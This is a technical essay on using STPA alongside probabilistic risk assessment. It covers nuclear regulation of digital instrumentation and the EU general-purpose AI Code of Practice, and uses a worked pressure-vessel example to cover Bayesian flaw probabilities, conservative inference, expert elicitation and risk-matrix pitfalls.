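*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 59 NRC staff took part in seminars, workshops and a discussion of how STPA relates to probabilistic risk assessment. The report is dated September 2021 but cites a standard released in February 2022. In the workshops, groups of two to eight people analysed two real nuclear systems without knowing that flaws in the designs had already caused trouble in service. Every group found real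 flaws that the original designers and reviewers had missed.

That is encouraging, though Thomas led the study and had co-written the STPA handbook, the groups could consult an expert, and the organisers had chosen systems that contained flaws. The exercise shows that regulators can learn to find design flaws with STPA. But no comparison group tried another method on the same designs, so there is little evidence of how often STPA would find flaws that a fresh team using fault trees would miss.

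Thomas and colleagues are more open to numbers than Leveson is. They suggest that STPA findings can inform a risk assessment's treatment of likelihood as well as its account of what could go wrong, but they give no procedure for doing so. The participating staff saw STPA and probabilistic risk assessment as complementary, and noted that assessments of US plants had modelled software only "very simplistically".

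The staff were more worried about how to judge an STPA. The NRC had no guidance for reviewing a safety case that relied on one in place of diverse equipment, and they weren't sure what further evidence such a case would need. But accepting STPA as a hazard analysis already had a precedent. According to NEI, the reactor company NuScale applied it to four safety systems, and NRC staff concluded that the work had identified the hazards of concern.

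NEI's 2021 draft uses STPA to address common-cause failure. The analyst first assumes that the entire digital system fails and uses the plant's existing risk assessment to calculate the increase in the yearly frequency of core damage. An increase above one in 1,000 requires a design change. The analyst assigns smaller increases one of four risk reduction objectives, from A for the largest to D for those of no more than one in a million. The analyst then carries out the STPA, chooses measures to prevent or catch each loss scenario, and scores those measures against a benchmark that depends on the objective.

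The number in this procedure measures how much the plant depends on the system. NEI states that the calculated change is not the core damage frequency to expect after installation, so the procedure does not assign a probability to any flaw.

The result depends on what "fails" means in the first step. Suppose the vessel's software stops running. Valve 1 stays shut, but the operator gets no false message and tries valve 2, which sticks on one demand in a hundred. The vessel is overpressured 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year. Suppose instead that the software leaves valve 1 shut and reports it open. If the operator always believes the report, every demand ends in overpressure, which then happens 0.1 times a year. An analyst who models total failure only as loss of function would underestimate the vessel's dependence on the software by a factor of a hundred.

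NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023) applies the division between random and systematic failures to STPA findings. A random loss scenario comes from a random hardware failure, and a systematic one comes from a cause that only a change to the design or procedures can remove. The vessel's main scenario fits neither category neatly, because it needs both a stuck valve and the reporting rule. It makes sense to give the valve a failure rate and treat the rule as a flaw to remove or guard against.

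The proposal was still under discussion two years later. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) lists a two-day demonstration of the method that July as a pre-submittal meeting. The wider estimation problem also remains. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, still count common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates among the challenges of digital control in nuclear plants.

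### What the EU Code asks of AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons or loss of human control over the model. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025.

Under Measure 3.4 of its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They must use methods that are at least state of the art, and must take account of what they have learned from model evaluations and serious incidents. The estimate can take the form of a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution. It may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a company could rate the probability of a harm as "unlikely"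 and its severity as "high" without giving a percentage.

On a plain reading, a Signatory could not leave out probability and describe only the strength of its controls, as Leveson's definition of risk would allow. The Code doesn't separate random failures from systematic ones, so it doesn't exempt harm caused by a design flaw. However, the estimate is for the systemic risk as a whole. Signatories also have to develop risk scenarios, and they could use STPA loss scenarios for this without giving each one a probability.

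Signatories can decide whether a risk is acceptable without relying on the estimate. They normally define measurable risk tiers by what the model can do, and may add risk estimates. A developer might therefore stop a release because a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, even if nobody can say how likely the harm is.

| Regime | Does it demand a number for design flaws? | What satisfies it instead |
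|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, with DO-178C for software | No. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to a catastrophic failure condition of the aircraft. | Development and checking objectives for software levels A to D |
| IEC 61508 | No. Engineers calculate the failure figure from random hardware failures. | Techniques suited to the required systematic capability |
| ISO 26262 | No. The numerical targets are for random hardware failures. | Methods suited to integrity levels A to D |
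| MIL-STD-882E | No, for software. | Analysis and testing set by the software's degree of control and the severity of harm |
| ISO 21448 | Not for each flaw. Validation targets can put a number on hazardous behaviour in use. | Analysis of triggering conditions, with testing against the acceptance criterion |
| US nuclear policy on digital common-cause failure | No. | An analysis that assumes the failure and shows that the plant copes, a risk-informed case, or both |
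| NEI's proposal for nuclear plants | No. It needs a number for the effect of total system failure. | STPA, with scored measures against each loss scenario |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Not for each flaw. Signatories estimate probability and severity for each systemic risk. | A qualitative estimate, such as "unlikely" and "high" |

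## Stating uncertainty about a design flaw as a degree of belief

Most of these regimes let an analyst deal with the vessel's reporting flaw without giving it a probability. The analyst may still want one, perhaps to decide whether a code review is worth paying for. The software either has the flaw or doesn't. On the Bayesian view, a person who can't check may still give a probability to the claim that the flaw is present, as long as everyone understands that the number measures that person's confidence.

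### A probability for something already true or false

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended this view in the 1930s by defining probability in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the vessel's software contains the reporting rule and nothing if it doesn't. If an engineer thinks 10 cents is a fair price, whether buying or selling, the engineer's probability for the flaw is 0.1. The price reflects what the engineer knows, so the probability is 0.1 even though the supplier could settle the bet by reading the code.

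De Finetti required a person's prices to be coherent, meaning that nobody can combine them into a set of bets that the person is certain to lose money on. An engineer who would pay 30 cents for a ticket on "flaw present" and 80 cents for one on "flaw absent" fails this test, since the pair costs $1.10 and always pays $1. But coherence is a weak requirement, because an engineer can meet it and still give the flaw a probability of 0.999 for no good reason.

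To be more than an opinion, the number should also be calibrated, so that about one in ten of the claims an engineer rates at 0.1 turn out to be true. The engineer should also revise it in response to evidence. If the software passes a test that would usually expose the flaw, the engineer should lower the probability by the amount Bayes' theorem gives. Calibration alone can be achieved without knowing anything about this particular program, for example by saying 0.1 every time when one in ten of the supplier's programs has the flaw.

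Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, applied this thinking to engineering. They define risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and use Bayes' theorem when extending the definition to cover uncertainty. In their terms, a frequency is how often something happens and a probability is how sure somebody is, so an analyst who is unsure of a frequency can assign probabilities to its possible values.

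### The pressure vessel with a belief in the sum

Let q be the analyst's probability that the reporting flaw is in the software. With the invented figures, a vessel has 0.001 overpressures a year if the flaw is present and 0.00001 if it is absent, so

expected frequency = q × 0.001 + (1 − q) × 0.00001

At q = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.000009, or about 0.00011 a year.

| q | Expected overpressures per vessel per year | Share from the case where the flaw is present |
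|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000505 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.000109 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.000011 | 9% |

The possibility of the flaw accounts for most of the expected frequency until q drops to about 0.01. At q = 0.1, doubling valve 2's failure probability raises the expected frequency by only 8%, while doubling q raises it by 91%. Doubling the demand rate or valve 1's failure probability doubles the expected frequency, but the analyst can get those two numbers from records and bench tests.

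Suppose the owner's limit is 0.0001 overpressures a year. The vessel's calculated rate is just over the limit if q, the degree of belief that the flaw exists, is 0.1, and just under it if q is 0.09. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one of those values over the other. The real vessel's rate is ten times the limit if the flaw exists and a tenth of the limit if it doesn't.

The average can also mislead the owner of a fleet, because it overstates the chance of at least one accident and understates the chance of several. Suppose a hundred vessels run the same software for 20 years, with q = 0.1, and the owner changes nothing after an accident. If an analyst gives each vessel an independent rate of 0.000109, the chance of at least one overpressure is about 20%, and the chance of two or more is 2%. But either all the vessels have the flaw or none do. Calculating the two cases separately and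 weighting them by their probabilities gives about 10% for at least one and 6% for two or more.

An analyst can avoid this by following Kaplan and Garrick and reporting both rows: a frequency of 0.001 with probability 0.1, and a frequency of 0.00001 with probability 0.9.

### The probability that software is free of faults

So far, q has covered one flaw that somebody has already described. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use a probability that covers every dangerous fault. They call software "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. A critical failure is a violation of the safety properties the system ought to have, even if the written requirements omit them. The vessel's software could therefore follow its specification exactly and still be imperfect.

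They also interpret the probability of imperfection as a frequency. It is the share of programs with at least one dangerous fault among all those that developers might have written for the same problem using the same process. An assessor has only one of these programs to examine, so the figure used in the calculation is still a degree of belief.

Rushby connects this belief to reliability with a short formula:

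P(failure on a demand) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect)

Perfect software adds nothing to the total probability of failure. Rushby notes that nuclear assessors traditionally give no credit for the quality of development, which amounts to setting the first factor, the probability of imperfection, to 1. They then have to show by testing alone that the second factor, the probability that imperfect software fails, is below, say, one in 10,000. If the development work justified a probability of imperfection of 0.1, they could make the same claim after testing to one in 1,000.

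The benefit is larger over a long service life. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) consider a system that will face 10,000 demands. An assessor could be 90% sure that its software will cause no accident by showing that the probability of failure on demand is no more than one in 100,000. A 90% probability that the software is fault-free would give at least the same assurance for any number of demands. They don't think this should satisfy a regulator by itself, because there would still be a 10% chance that the software has a fault, and it might then fail on one flight in a hundred.

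Littlewood and Rushby's main result concerns a pair of protection systems, either of which can make a plant safe. One of them worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with a primary system of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired secondary. An assessor can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two complex channels, since a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. But whether the simple channel is perfect is a fact about its whole design, and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If the assessor assumes that an imperfect simple channel always fails when the complex one does, then

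P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

C is the assessor's probability for faults that would defeat both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for failure of the complex channel and one in 100 for imperfection of the simple one. The result is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from C.

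This is awkward for anyone with a list of STPA findings, because many of those findings belong in C. The vessel's two valves are supposed to back each other up, but the reporting rule, which is part of neither valve, defeats that arrangement. Littlewood and Rushby take their value for C from the limits that British assessors place on any claim, rather than calculating it from evidence. They accept that C may set the limit on the reliability anyone can claim. STPA can help by replacing a general allowance for shared faults with a list of specific ones to check.

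### Committing to less and assuming the worst

The probability that software is fault-free doesn't measure how often it would fail if it had faults. A standard Bayesian calculation needs a prior, a distribution of belief over every possible failure probability before the test results are known. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply one. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see few products and rarely learn how reliable those products were.

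Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation then uses whichever prior, among all those consistent with these beliefs, gives the worst answer. In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the only belief is P, the probability that the software is fault-free. Suppose the software has handled k demands without failure. The probability that it handles the next m is then at least the smallest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of

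[P + (1 − P)(1 − x)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − x)ᵏ]

where x is the probability of failure on demand if the software has faults.

A fleet of a hundred vessels meets about ten demands a year. Suppose the software has passed 300 realistic simulated demands, P is 0.9, and the owner wants to know the chance that it will handle the next 300, which is some 30 years of service. If x were 0.1, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault, so passing them makes future success nearly certain. If x were 0.0001, the fault would rarely show, and the chance of success would be 99.7%. The chance is lowest, at 97.4%, when x is about 0.0024, because such a fault has roughly an even chance of going undetected in 300 tests and is then quite likely to cause trouble in service. The owner can therefore claim at least 97.4% without knowing x. With P = 0.5, the minimum is 83%.

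These figures depend only on P and on the ratio of future demands to past ones. Strigini and Povyakalo report matching results for a fleet of cars that has gone a year without a failure. The chance of another such year is more than 95% with P = 0.9 and more than 80% with P = 0.5. By comparison, Rushby puts the chance that the Airbus A320 family will fly another 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure at about 50%, based only on its record of about 100 million such hours. So even a modest belief that a system is free of faults considerably raises the estimated chance that it will keep running without failure, if somebody can justify that belief.

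Filling the gap with a flat prior, which treats every value of x as equally likely, can understate the risk of failure. A flat prior looks cautious because it implies that faulty software fails on half of all demands. But software that bad would fail a test almost at once, so a short run of successes nearly rules it out. In the vessel example, with P = 0.9, a flat prior gives a 0.02% chance of failure over the next 300 demands, compared with 2.6% under the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of caution deceptive.

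Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, generalise the method. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and gives each range i a probability pᵢ. With no failures so far, the guaranteed chance of m further successes is the smallest value of

Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ᵏ⁺ᵐ / Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ᵏ

where each xᵢ can lie anywhere in its own range. In one of their examples, an assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. A second assessor commits only to what that flat prior implies about three ranges: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The second assessor needs 46,861. The tenfold difference shows how much the first assessor was relying on the exact shape of a distribution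 that probably nobody had evidence for.

Salako and Muhammad stress that the most conservative prior for one claim may not be the most conservative for another, so an assessor can't reuse it to argue for something else. The formulas also assume that demands succeed or fail independently, and Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from that assumption had a significant effect. If P is the assessor's only stated belief, a single failure destroys the argument, because it shows that the software has a fault and no stated belief rules out its failing nearly every time. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as an advantage, because engineers also withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails.

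### Getting q from people

These calculations all depend on somebody's judgment, in which Leveson has little faith. She draws on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people assess risks. People deny uncertainty and their own vulnerability, and they prefer estimates that fit what they already believe. They often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of a way it might happen, and they tend to stop looking for causes once they have found one. They also give dramatic changes more weight than slow ones.

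An engineer who can't imagine why a programmer would write the reporting rule may therefore set q far too low. Leveson recommends a structured search such as STPA because it makes people consider scenarios that wouldn't otherwise come to mind. But after an afternoon tracing how a stuck valve could lead to a false message and then an explosion, the team can picture the accident vividly, and the same bias may lead them to set q too high.

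Psychologists who test calibration have found that people are overconfident in most tasks. They have also found that people act as if they could distinguish levels of uncertainty much more finely than they can, which is another reason not to care whether q is 0.09 or 0.1.

Structured elicitation aims to reduce these errors, and it begins by wording the claim so that it can be checked. A reviewer with the code could settle in minutes whether "the delivered software records valve 1 as open without a position reading", but nobody could show that "the reporting logic is weak" is wrong. Beliefs about listed flaws have an advantage over beliefs about failure rates, because an expert can find out fairly soon whether the flaw was there.

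The experts then need evidence to start from. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest looking at how the same organisation's earlier, similar products turned out, or at the share of faults that its checks are known to catch. Both kinds of evidence are imperfect. Nobody can be certain that an old product is fault-free, only that it has survived close inspection and long use. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore treat such a product as having a failure probability near zero instead of exactly zero, and the worst-case method still works.

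A Delphi exercise is a common protocol in which each expert gives an estimate privately, reads the others' estimates and reasons, and then revises. This makes it harder for a senior engineer to sway everyone else's estimate by speaking first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a version in which language models play all the experts. They want estimates that an outsider can reproduce, because those from human panels are hard to reproduce. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, so a panel of models needs checking against known answers as much as a panel of people does.

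A facilitator can do that checking with calibration questions, whose answers the facilitator knows and the experts don't. For the vessel, these might be old STPA findings on other controllers whose code somebody has since read. A common way to mark the answers is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". Lower scores are better. An expert who says 0.1 scores 0.01 if the flaw is absent and 0.81 if it is present. Experts get the best expected score by stating what they believe. An expert who believes 0.1 has an expected score of 0.09 if they say so, and 0.098 if they say 0.01 to sound reassuring.

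Small probabilities are hard to check in this way. Suppose an expert gives each of 50 findings a probability of 0.01, but flaws of this sort are present one time in twenty. There is still about an 8% chance that none of the 50 is present, which would make the expert's estimates look accurate.

Roger Cooke, working at Delft University of Technology, went further and used the answers to decide how much weight to give each expert. The experts give ranges for uncertain quantities, and experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow get more weight. For yes-or-no claims such as the reporting flaw, a facilitator could base the weights on Brier scores instead, though an expert's score on a handful of questions depends a good deal on luck.

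Asking the experts for a range for q also helps. If they can only say that q lies between 0.03 and 0.3, the vessel's expected frequency lies between 0.00004 and 0.0003 a year. The owner's limit of 0.0001 falls inside that range, and the owner should know this before claiming that the vessel passes.

Small doubts about separate findings also add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming independence. Likewise, a supplier who claims with 95% confidence that none of seven listed flaws is present needs to be 99.3% sure that each one is absent. If the same careless team wrote all the code, the flaws will tend to occur together and the calculation will be different, but then the experts also have to judge how closely the flaws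 are linked.

### Fixing the flaw, missing flaws and false precision

Leveson's advice to remove a known flaw instead of assigning it a probability is a weak objection to q, because if the analyst knows that the flaw is there, q is 1 and there is nothing to estimate. A degree of belief is useful when nobody has been able to look for the flaw, or when the supplier has sent a correction and the owner isn't sure that it works. A low q could still give a manager an excuse not to look. The best protection against that is to use q to decide whether looking is worthwhile.

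Suppose each overpressure does $10 million of damage, leaving injuries aside. Over 20 years, the flaw would add about two overpressures across the fleet of a hundred vessels, at a cost of about $20 million. Fitting position sensors throughout the fleet would prevent this and cost $1 million. A code review would cost $20,000 and reveal for certain whether the flaw is present. At q = 0.1, the owner's choices have these expected costs:

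- Doing nothing costs 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million.
- Fitting the sensors without looking costs $1 million.
- Reviewing the code, and fitting the sensors only if the flaw is there, costs $20,000 + 0.1 × $1 million = $120,000.

The review is by far the cheapest choice, and it stays the cheapest for any q between about 0.001 and 0.98. An owner with only a vague idea of q can therefore make this decision with confidence. Counting injuries would strengthen the case against doing nothing.

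An analyst can use the same reasoning to decide which finding to test first. For example, another flaw might be as likely as not to be present but add only 0.00002 overpressures a year if it is. That flaw contributes 0.00001 to the expected frequency, while the reporting flaw, at q = 0.1, contributes about 0.0001. If the two checks cost the same, the analyst should start with the reporting flaw, although it is much less likely to be present.

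Flaws that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. An expert can compare the reporting rule with similar rules in other controllers, but it isn't obvious what to compare an unimagined flaw with. One option is to use the record of whole systems. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, point out that the first few flights of new launch vehicles have been relatively risky because of failure modes that engineers had not known about or had underrated. They write that a new rocket has a very real chance of at least one failure in its first several flights, unless it is unlike its predecessors. So an engineer can form a reasonable belief that something is missing from the list without knowing what it is.

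That belief is much weaker than a belief about the reporting rule. Youngblood and Dezfuli say that these records are only weakly predictive of the risk on a first flight. An analyst also has to choose which earlier systems count as similar, and different choices can give very different answers. Reading the code can't settle the matter either, because a reviewer who finds no flaw may have missed it too. For unlisted flaws, a degree of belief can justify keeping a margin of safety or starting service with a small fleet, but it poorly supports a claim that the total risk is below a limit.

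The complaint that a precise number conceals ignorance has more merit, because a single figure doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. One engineer might say q = 0.5 because half of the supplier's last 40 controllers had the reporting rule, and another might say it because they have no idea. Both would accept the same bets today, but if the next ten controllers don't have the rule, the first engineer should lower q a little and the second should lower it a lot.

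Some statisticians respond by using imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a range of values or a set of distributions. Youngblood and Dezfuli describe one such approach, called robust Bayes. The analyst takes every prior that is reasonably consistent with what people know, updates each on the evidence, and checks whether they all lead to the same decision. In the choice between doing nothing, fitting sensors and reviewing the code, all the priors lead to the same decision. When priors lead to different decisions, the analyst has no agreed way to weight them, and so can only put bounds on the expected value of further investigation.

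The owner's limit of 0.0001 overpressures a year is a case of that kind. With q anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3, the vessel meets the limit under some priors and fails it under others. An analyst could force an answer by picking q = 0.08, but it would be more honest to report that the evidence doesn't yet show whether the vessel meets the limit, and that reading the code would show this.

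## Ranking loss scenarios with a risk matrix

Analysts can't spend a week working out the likelihood of every STPA finding, as they might for the vessel's reporting flaw. Berger (2024) warns in *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, that the method can produce hundreds or thousands of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios but has no procedure for ranking them.

The problem is worse for a system that already exists. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) analysed the backup cooling for a spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, where staff open the valves and switch on the pump by hand. Even this fairly simple system produced many scenarios, and Koivisto doubts that the owner of a finished plant could deal with all of them. Many teams in this position use a risk matrix.

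### Placing the false valve report in a matrix

MIL-STD-882E contains a typical matrix, which Leveson reprints in her 2019 paper:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
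| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth row is for hazards that the designers have eliminated.

The severity column is usually the easier choice. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, defines the severity categories for a military aircraft. Death or permanent total disability is catastrophic, an injury requiring hospitalization is critical, one causing missed workdays is marginal, and anything less is negligible. An exploding vessel could kill someone, so the false valve report belongs in the catastrophic column.

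Choosing the row is harder, because the standard describes the probability levels largely in words. They range from events that happen often in the life of one item to events too unlikely to expect. With the invented figures, a vessel with the flaw has 0.001 overpressures a year, or about a 2% chance of one in a 20-year life. Going by the words alone, an engineer would probably call that "remote", which makes the risk serious. Without the flaw, the chance is 0.02%, which could be called "remote" or "improbable". So the flaw makes overpressure a hundred times as frequent but moves the vessel by at most one row.

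The row also depends on how many vessels the analyst counts. Across a hundred vessels with the flaw, the owner should expect two overpressures in 20 years. That sounds at least "occasional", which raises the risk to high.

The likelihood and severity should also describe the same event. The 2% is the chance of an overpressure, but the deaths come from an explosion, and in the earlier figures only one overpressure in ten burst the vessel. Pairing the likelihood of the hazard with the severity of the worst loss overstates the risk. This may be a sensible precaution, but the analyst has to apply it to every scenario or the ranking will be skewed.

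### How a matrix can reverse the true order

A risk matrix can rank smaller risks above larger ones. Leveson cites Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices* (2008) as finding that matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when more severe events are less frequent. A matrix's broad categories also lose detail, though a team that only wants a rough ranking may not mind.

Cox's example needs only a two-by-two matrix. Measure severity and likelihood on scales from 0 to 1, and let the true risk be their product. Cut each scale at 0.5. A scenario gets a low rating if both values are below the cut, medium if one is above it, and high if both are. Now suppose that every scenario on the list happens to satisfy

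likelihood = 0.75 − severity

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

The same thing happens all along the line. Scenarios with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 get a low rating, and their product is between 0.125 and 0.141. All the others get a medium rating, and their product is less than 0.125. Every low-rated scenario on the line is therefore riskier than every medium-rated one, so a team would do better to address these scenarios in random order than in order of rating.

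Cox chose the line to produce this result, and a matrix does much better if severe events also tend to be frequent. But safety engineers try to make the worst events the rarest, and the aviation rules described earlier require it. The scenarios left after competent design work may well follow the same pattern as Cox's, with the more severe ones being less frequent.

The military matrix has more cells, but it can also rank losses in the reverse order of their expected damage. Gregorian and Yoo count $50,000 of damage as marginal and $5,000 as negligible. The matrix rates an improbable $50,000 loss as medium risk and an occasional $5,000 loss as low risk. But the smaller loss carries more expected damage if "occasional" events are more than ten times as frequent as "improbable" ones, which is very likely because the two categories are two rows apart.

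An analyst can also change a rating without changing the system. Koivisto notes that the number of loss scenarios depends heavily on how willing the analyst is to combine similar causes. Suppose one analyst lists "valve 1 sticks and the software reports it open" as a single scenario, and another lists it ten times, once for each cause of sticking, such as corrosion, debris or ice. Each of the ten has perhaps a tenth of the frequency and could fall in a lower row of the matrix, though the vessel is just as dangerous.

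### Rating hazards and judging the controls

Leveson's first remedy is to rate hazards instead of failures. A team that rated the vessel's failures would find a stuck valve 1 tolerable, because valve 2 is a backup. The team would not rate the software at all, because it hasn't failed. Leveson makes a similar point about a helicopter flying in poor visibility. Losing only the altitude reading, the heading or the crew's intercom might be manageable, but losing several at once could be deadly, and a matrix that rates each loss separately doesn't show this.

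A hazard's severity comes directly from the loss it leads to. Rating hazards also deals with the problem of splitting, if the team rates a hazard such as "the vessel is above its safe pressure" once and uses its scenarios, including those caused by design errors, as evidence for that rating.

For likelihood, Leveson suggests judging how strong a control the designers could apply to each causal factor in a scenario. Her scale has four levels, shown here with measures that would suit the vessel:

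| Strength of the available control, strongest first | Measure against the vessel's main scenario |
|---|---|
| Design and high assurance can eliminate the causal factor. | Remove the rule that records valve 1 as open as soon as the software sends the command. |
| System design can reduce or control how often it occurs. | Fit a valve 1 that sticks less often. |
| Design or operating procedures can detect and mitigate it. | Sound an alarm if the pressure hasn't begun to fall soon after the command. |
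| Only training and procedures are available. | Teach operators to check the pressure before believing the valve message. |

The reporting rule gets the strongest rating because the designers can remove it from the software. Leveson therefore considers it an unlikely cause of an explosion. Valve 1 sticking gets a weaker rating because no design can rule it out. A scenario with several causal factors can therefore have several ratings, and Leveson gives no fixed rule for combining them or for converting the four levels into the matrix's five rows. She suggests refinements, such as grading how thoroughly a control handles the factor, giving credit for a combination of controls, and calculating the benefit of redundancy where the cause is a critical hardware failure.

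Leveson acknowledges that the approach assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely. She considers this better than assuming that old failure rates will apply to new systems or that rigorous software development removes the risk.

She had already used a version of this in two NASA projects. In one, engineers compared hundreds of possible designs for crewed space exploration, including some with nuclear power, for which past missions offered little guidance. Her team replaced likelihood with mitigatability, or how readily the designers could counter a hazard. Experts rated the cost and difficulty of each countermeasure as low, medium or high and its effectiveness from 1 to 4. They rated the worst-case loss separately for people, mission and equipment. A program then combined the ratings into a weighted average for each design.

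The other project evaluated new tools for air traffic controllers. Existing air traffic control was already very safe, so the team rated how much each tool might degrade it. They asked, for example, whether a tool would reduce safety margins, make controllers less aware of the traffic, or erode the skills they would need if the tool stopped working. In both projects, the engineers compared proposals for the same job, and control strength is better suited to that than to predicting accidents.

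### The STPA-informed matrix

Gregorian and Yoo turned Leveson's scale into a scoring system that US defence projects could use. They interviewed 23 people who work with risk in that sector and heard that many teams fill in risk assessments as a formality. They also heard that different organisations use the same words for different levels of risk.

In their system, a measure that reduces a causal factor through design scores 3. Detecting the factor and responding to it scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. Each type of measure counts only once, so two design changes still score 3 and the highest possible total is 6. A factor that the designers eliminate goes in a separate row. Each total has a matching probability level in the military standard:

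| Combined score | Matching probability level |
|---|---|
| 0 | Frequent |
| 1 | Probable |
| 2 or 3 | Occasional |
| 4 or 5 | Remote |
| 6 | Improbable |

Assessors then rate how severe the loss would be with each measure in place, from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for negligible. They average these ratings and round down. If three measures would leave severities of 4, 3 and 3, the average of 3.33 rounds down to 3, so the scenario counts as marginal.

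Suppose the vessel's owner keeps the reporting rule but buys a valve 1 that is ten times as reliable, adds a pressure alarm and trains the operators. The score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, or "improbable". If the alarm and training together catch half of the false reports, there are still 0.00005 overpressures a year. Suppose instead the owner only fits a position sensor and changes the rule to rely on it. An assessor might score this as 3, or "occasional", because a sensor can fail, so it doesn't completely eliminate the problem. Yet if the sensor rarely fails, there are about 0.00001 overpressures a year, a fifth as many as with the three measures that scored 6.

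Averaging the severity scores can also raise the risk rating when a new control makes the system safer. Gregorian and Yoo use the example of a mountain path. A guard rail makes a fall less likely but no less deadly, so the severity stays at 1. A safety net makes a fall negligible, with a severity of 4. With only the net, the path scores 3 for its controls and 4 for severity, which is a low risk in the matrix. Adding the rail leaves the control score at 3, because both are design measures, but changes the average severity score to 2.5, which rounds down to 2. The risk rating is then serious.

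Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge some of the weaknesses. They spaced the scores equally because equal steps are easy to use, but say that scores such as 1, 5 and 15 might describe the measures better. They also expect some managers to adjust scores to avoid a high rating, so they want the people who judge the measures to be different from those who judge the severity. They demonstrate the method on a hypothetical future military helicopter, which has no service record to compare with the ranking.

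### Risk priority numbers

Kim, Lundteigen and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of risk priority number to systems-theoretic process analysis*, rank findings by multiplying scores, and Berger includes their method in the VTT guide. An analyst first scores each unsafe control action:

priority of the action = severity × time available to respond × strength of knowledge

The team sets aside the actions with the lowest numbers and looks for loss scenarios only for the rest. Each scenario then gets its own number:

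priority of the scenario = priority of the action × likelihood × strength of knowledge about the scenario

Every factor runs from 1 to 5, and a higher number makes the finding more urgent. A 5 for time means the loss follows quickly, and a 5 for knowledge means the analyst knows little. An action can therefore score up to 125 and a scenario up to 3,125.

Kim and colleagues tried this method on a subsea gas compression system and screened out 38 of 130 unsafe control actions and 258 of 976 loss scenarios, a little over a quarter of each. This may save less work than it seems to, because in Berger's experience the method shifts work to estimating the factors rather than reducing it, although the ranking helps later, when engineers turn the findings into requirements.

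Finnish researchers have since applied the method to nuclear plants. *Applying Priority-Informed STPA to a Nuclear I&C System* (Berger, Tiusanen and colleagues, 2024) uses it on the feed water system of two units at Olkiluoto. Koivisto suggests it as a "crude" way to rank the Loviisa scenarios, but doesn't calculate any numbers for them.

Including strength of knowledge keeps a risk the team hardly understands from dropping off the list just because someone guessed a low likelihood. But it can also make a design flaw look less urgent to fix once the analyst has confirmed it. Suppose the action of leaving valve 2 shut scores 40. Before anyone reads the vessel's code, the analyst gives the false-report scenario a 2 for likelihood and a 4 for knowledge, so its priority is 40 × 2 × 4 = 320. Then the analyst reads the code and finds the rule. Likelihood rises to 3, but knowledge is now excellent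 and scores 1, so the priority falls to 120. The first priority was a good reason to read the code, but the analyst needs a separate ranking to decide what to repair.

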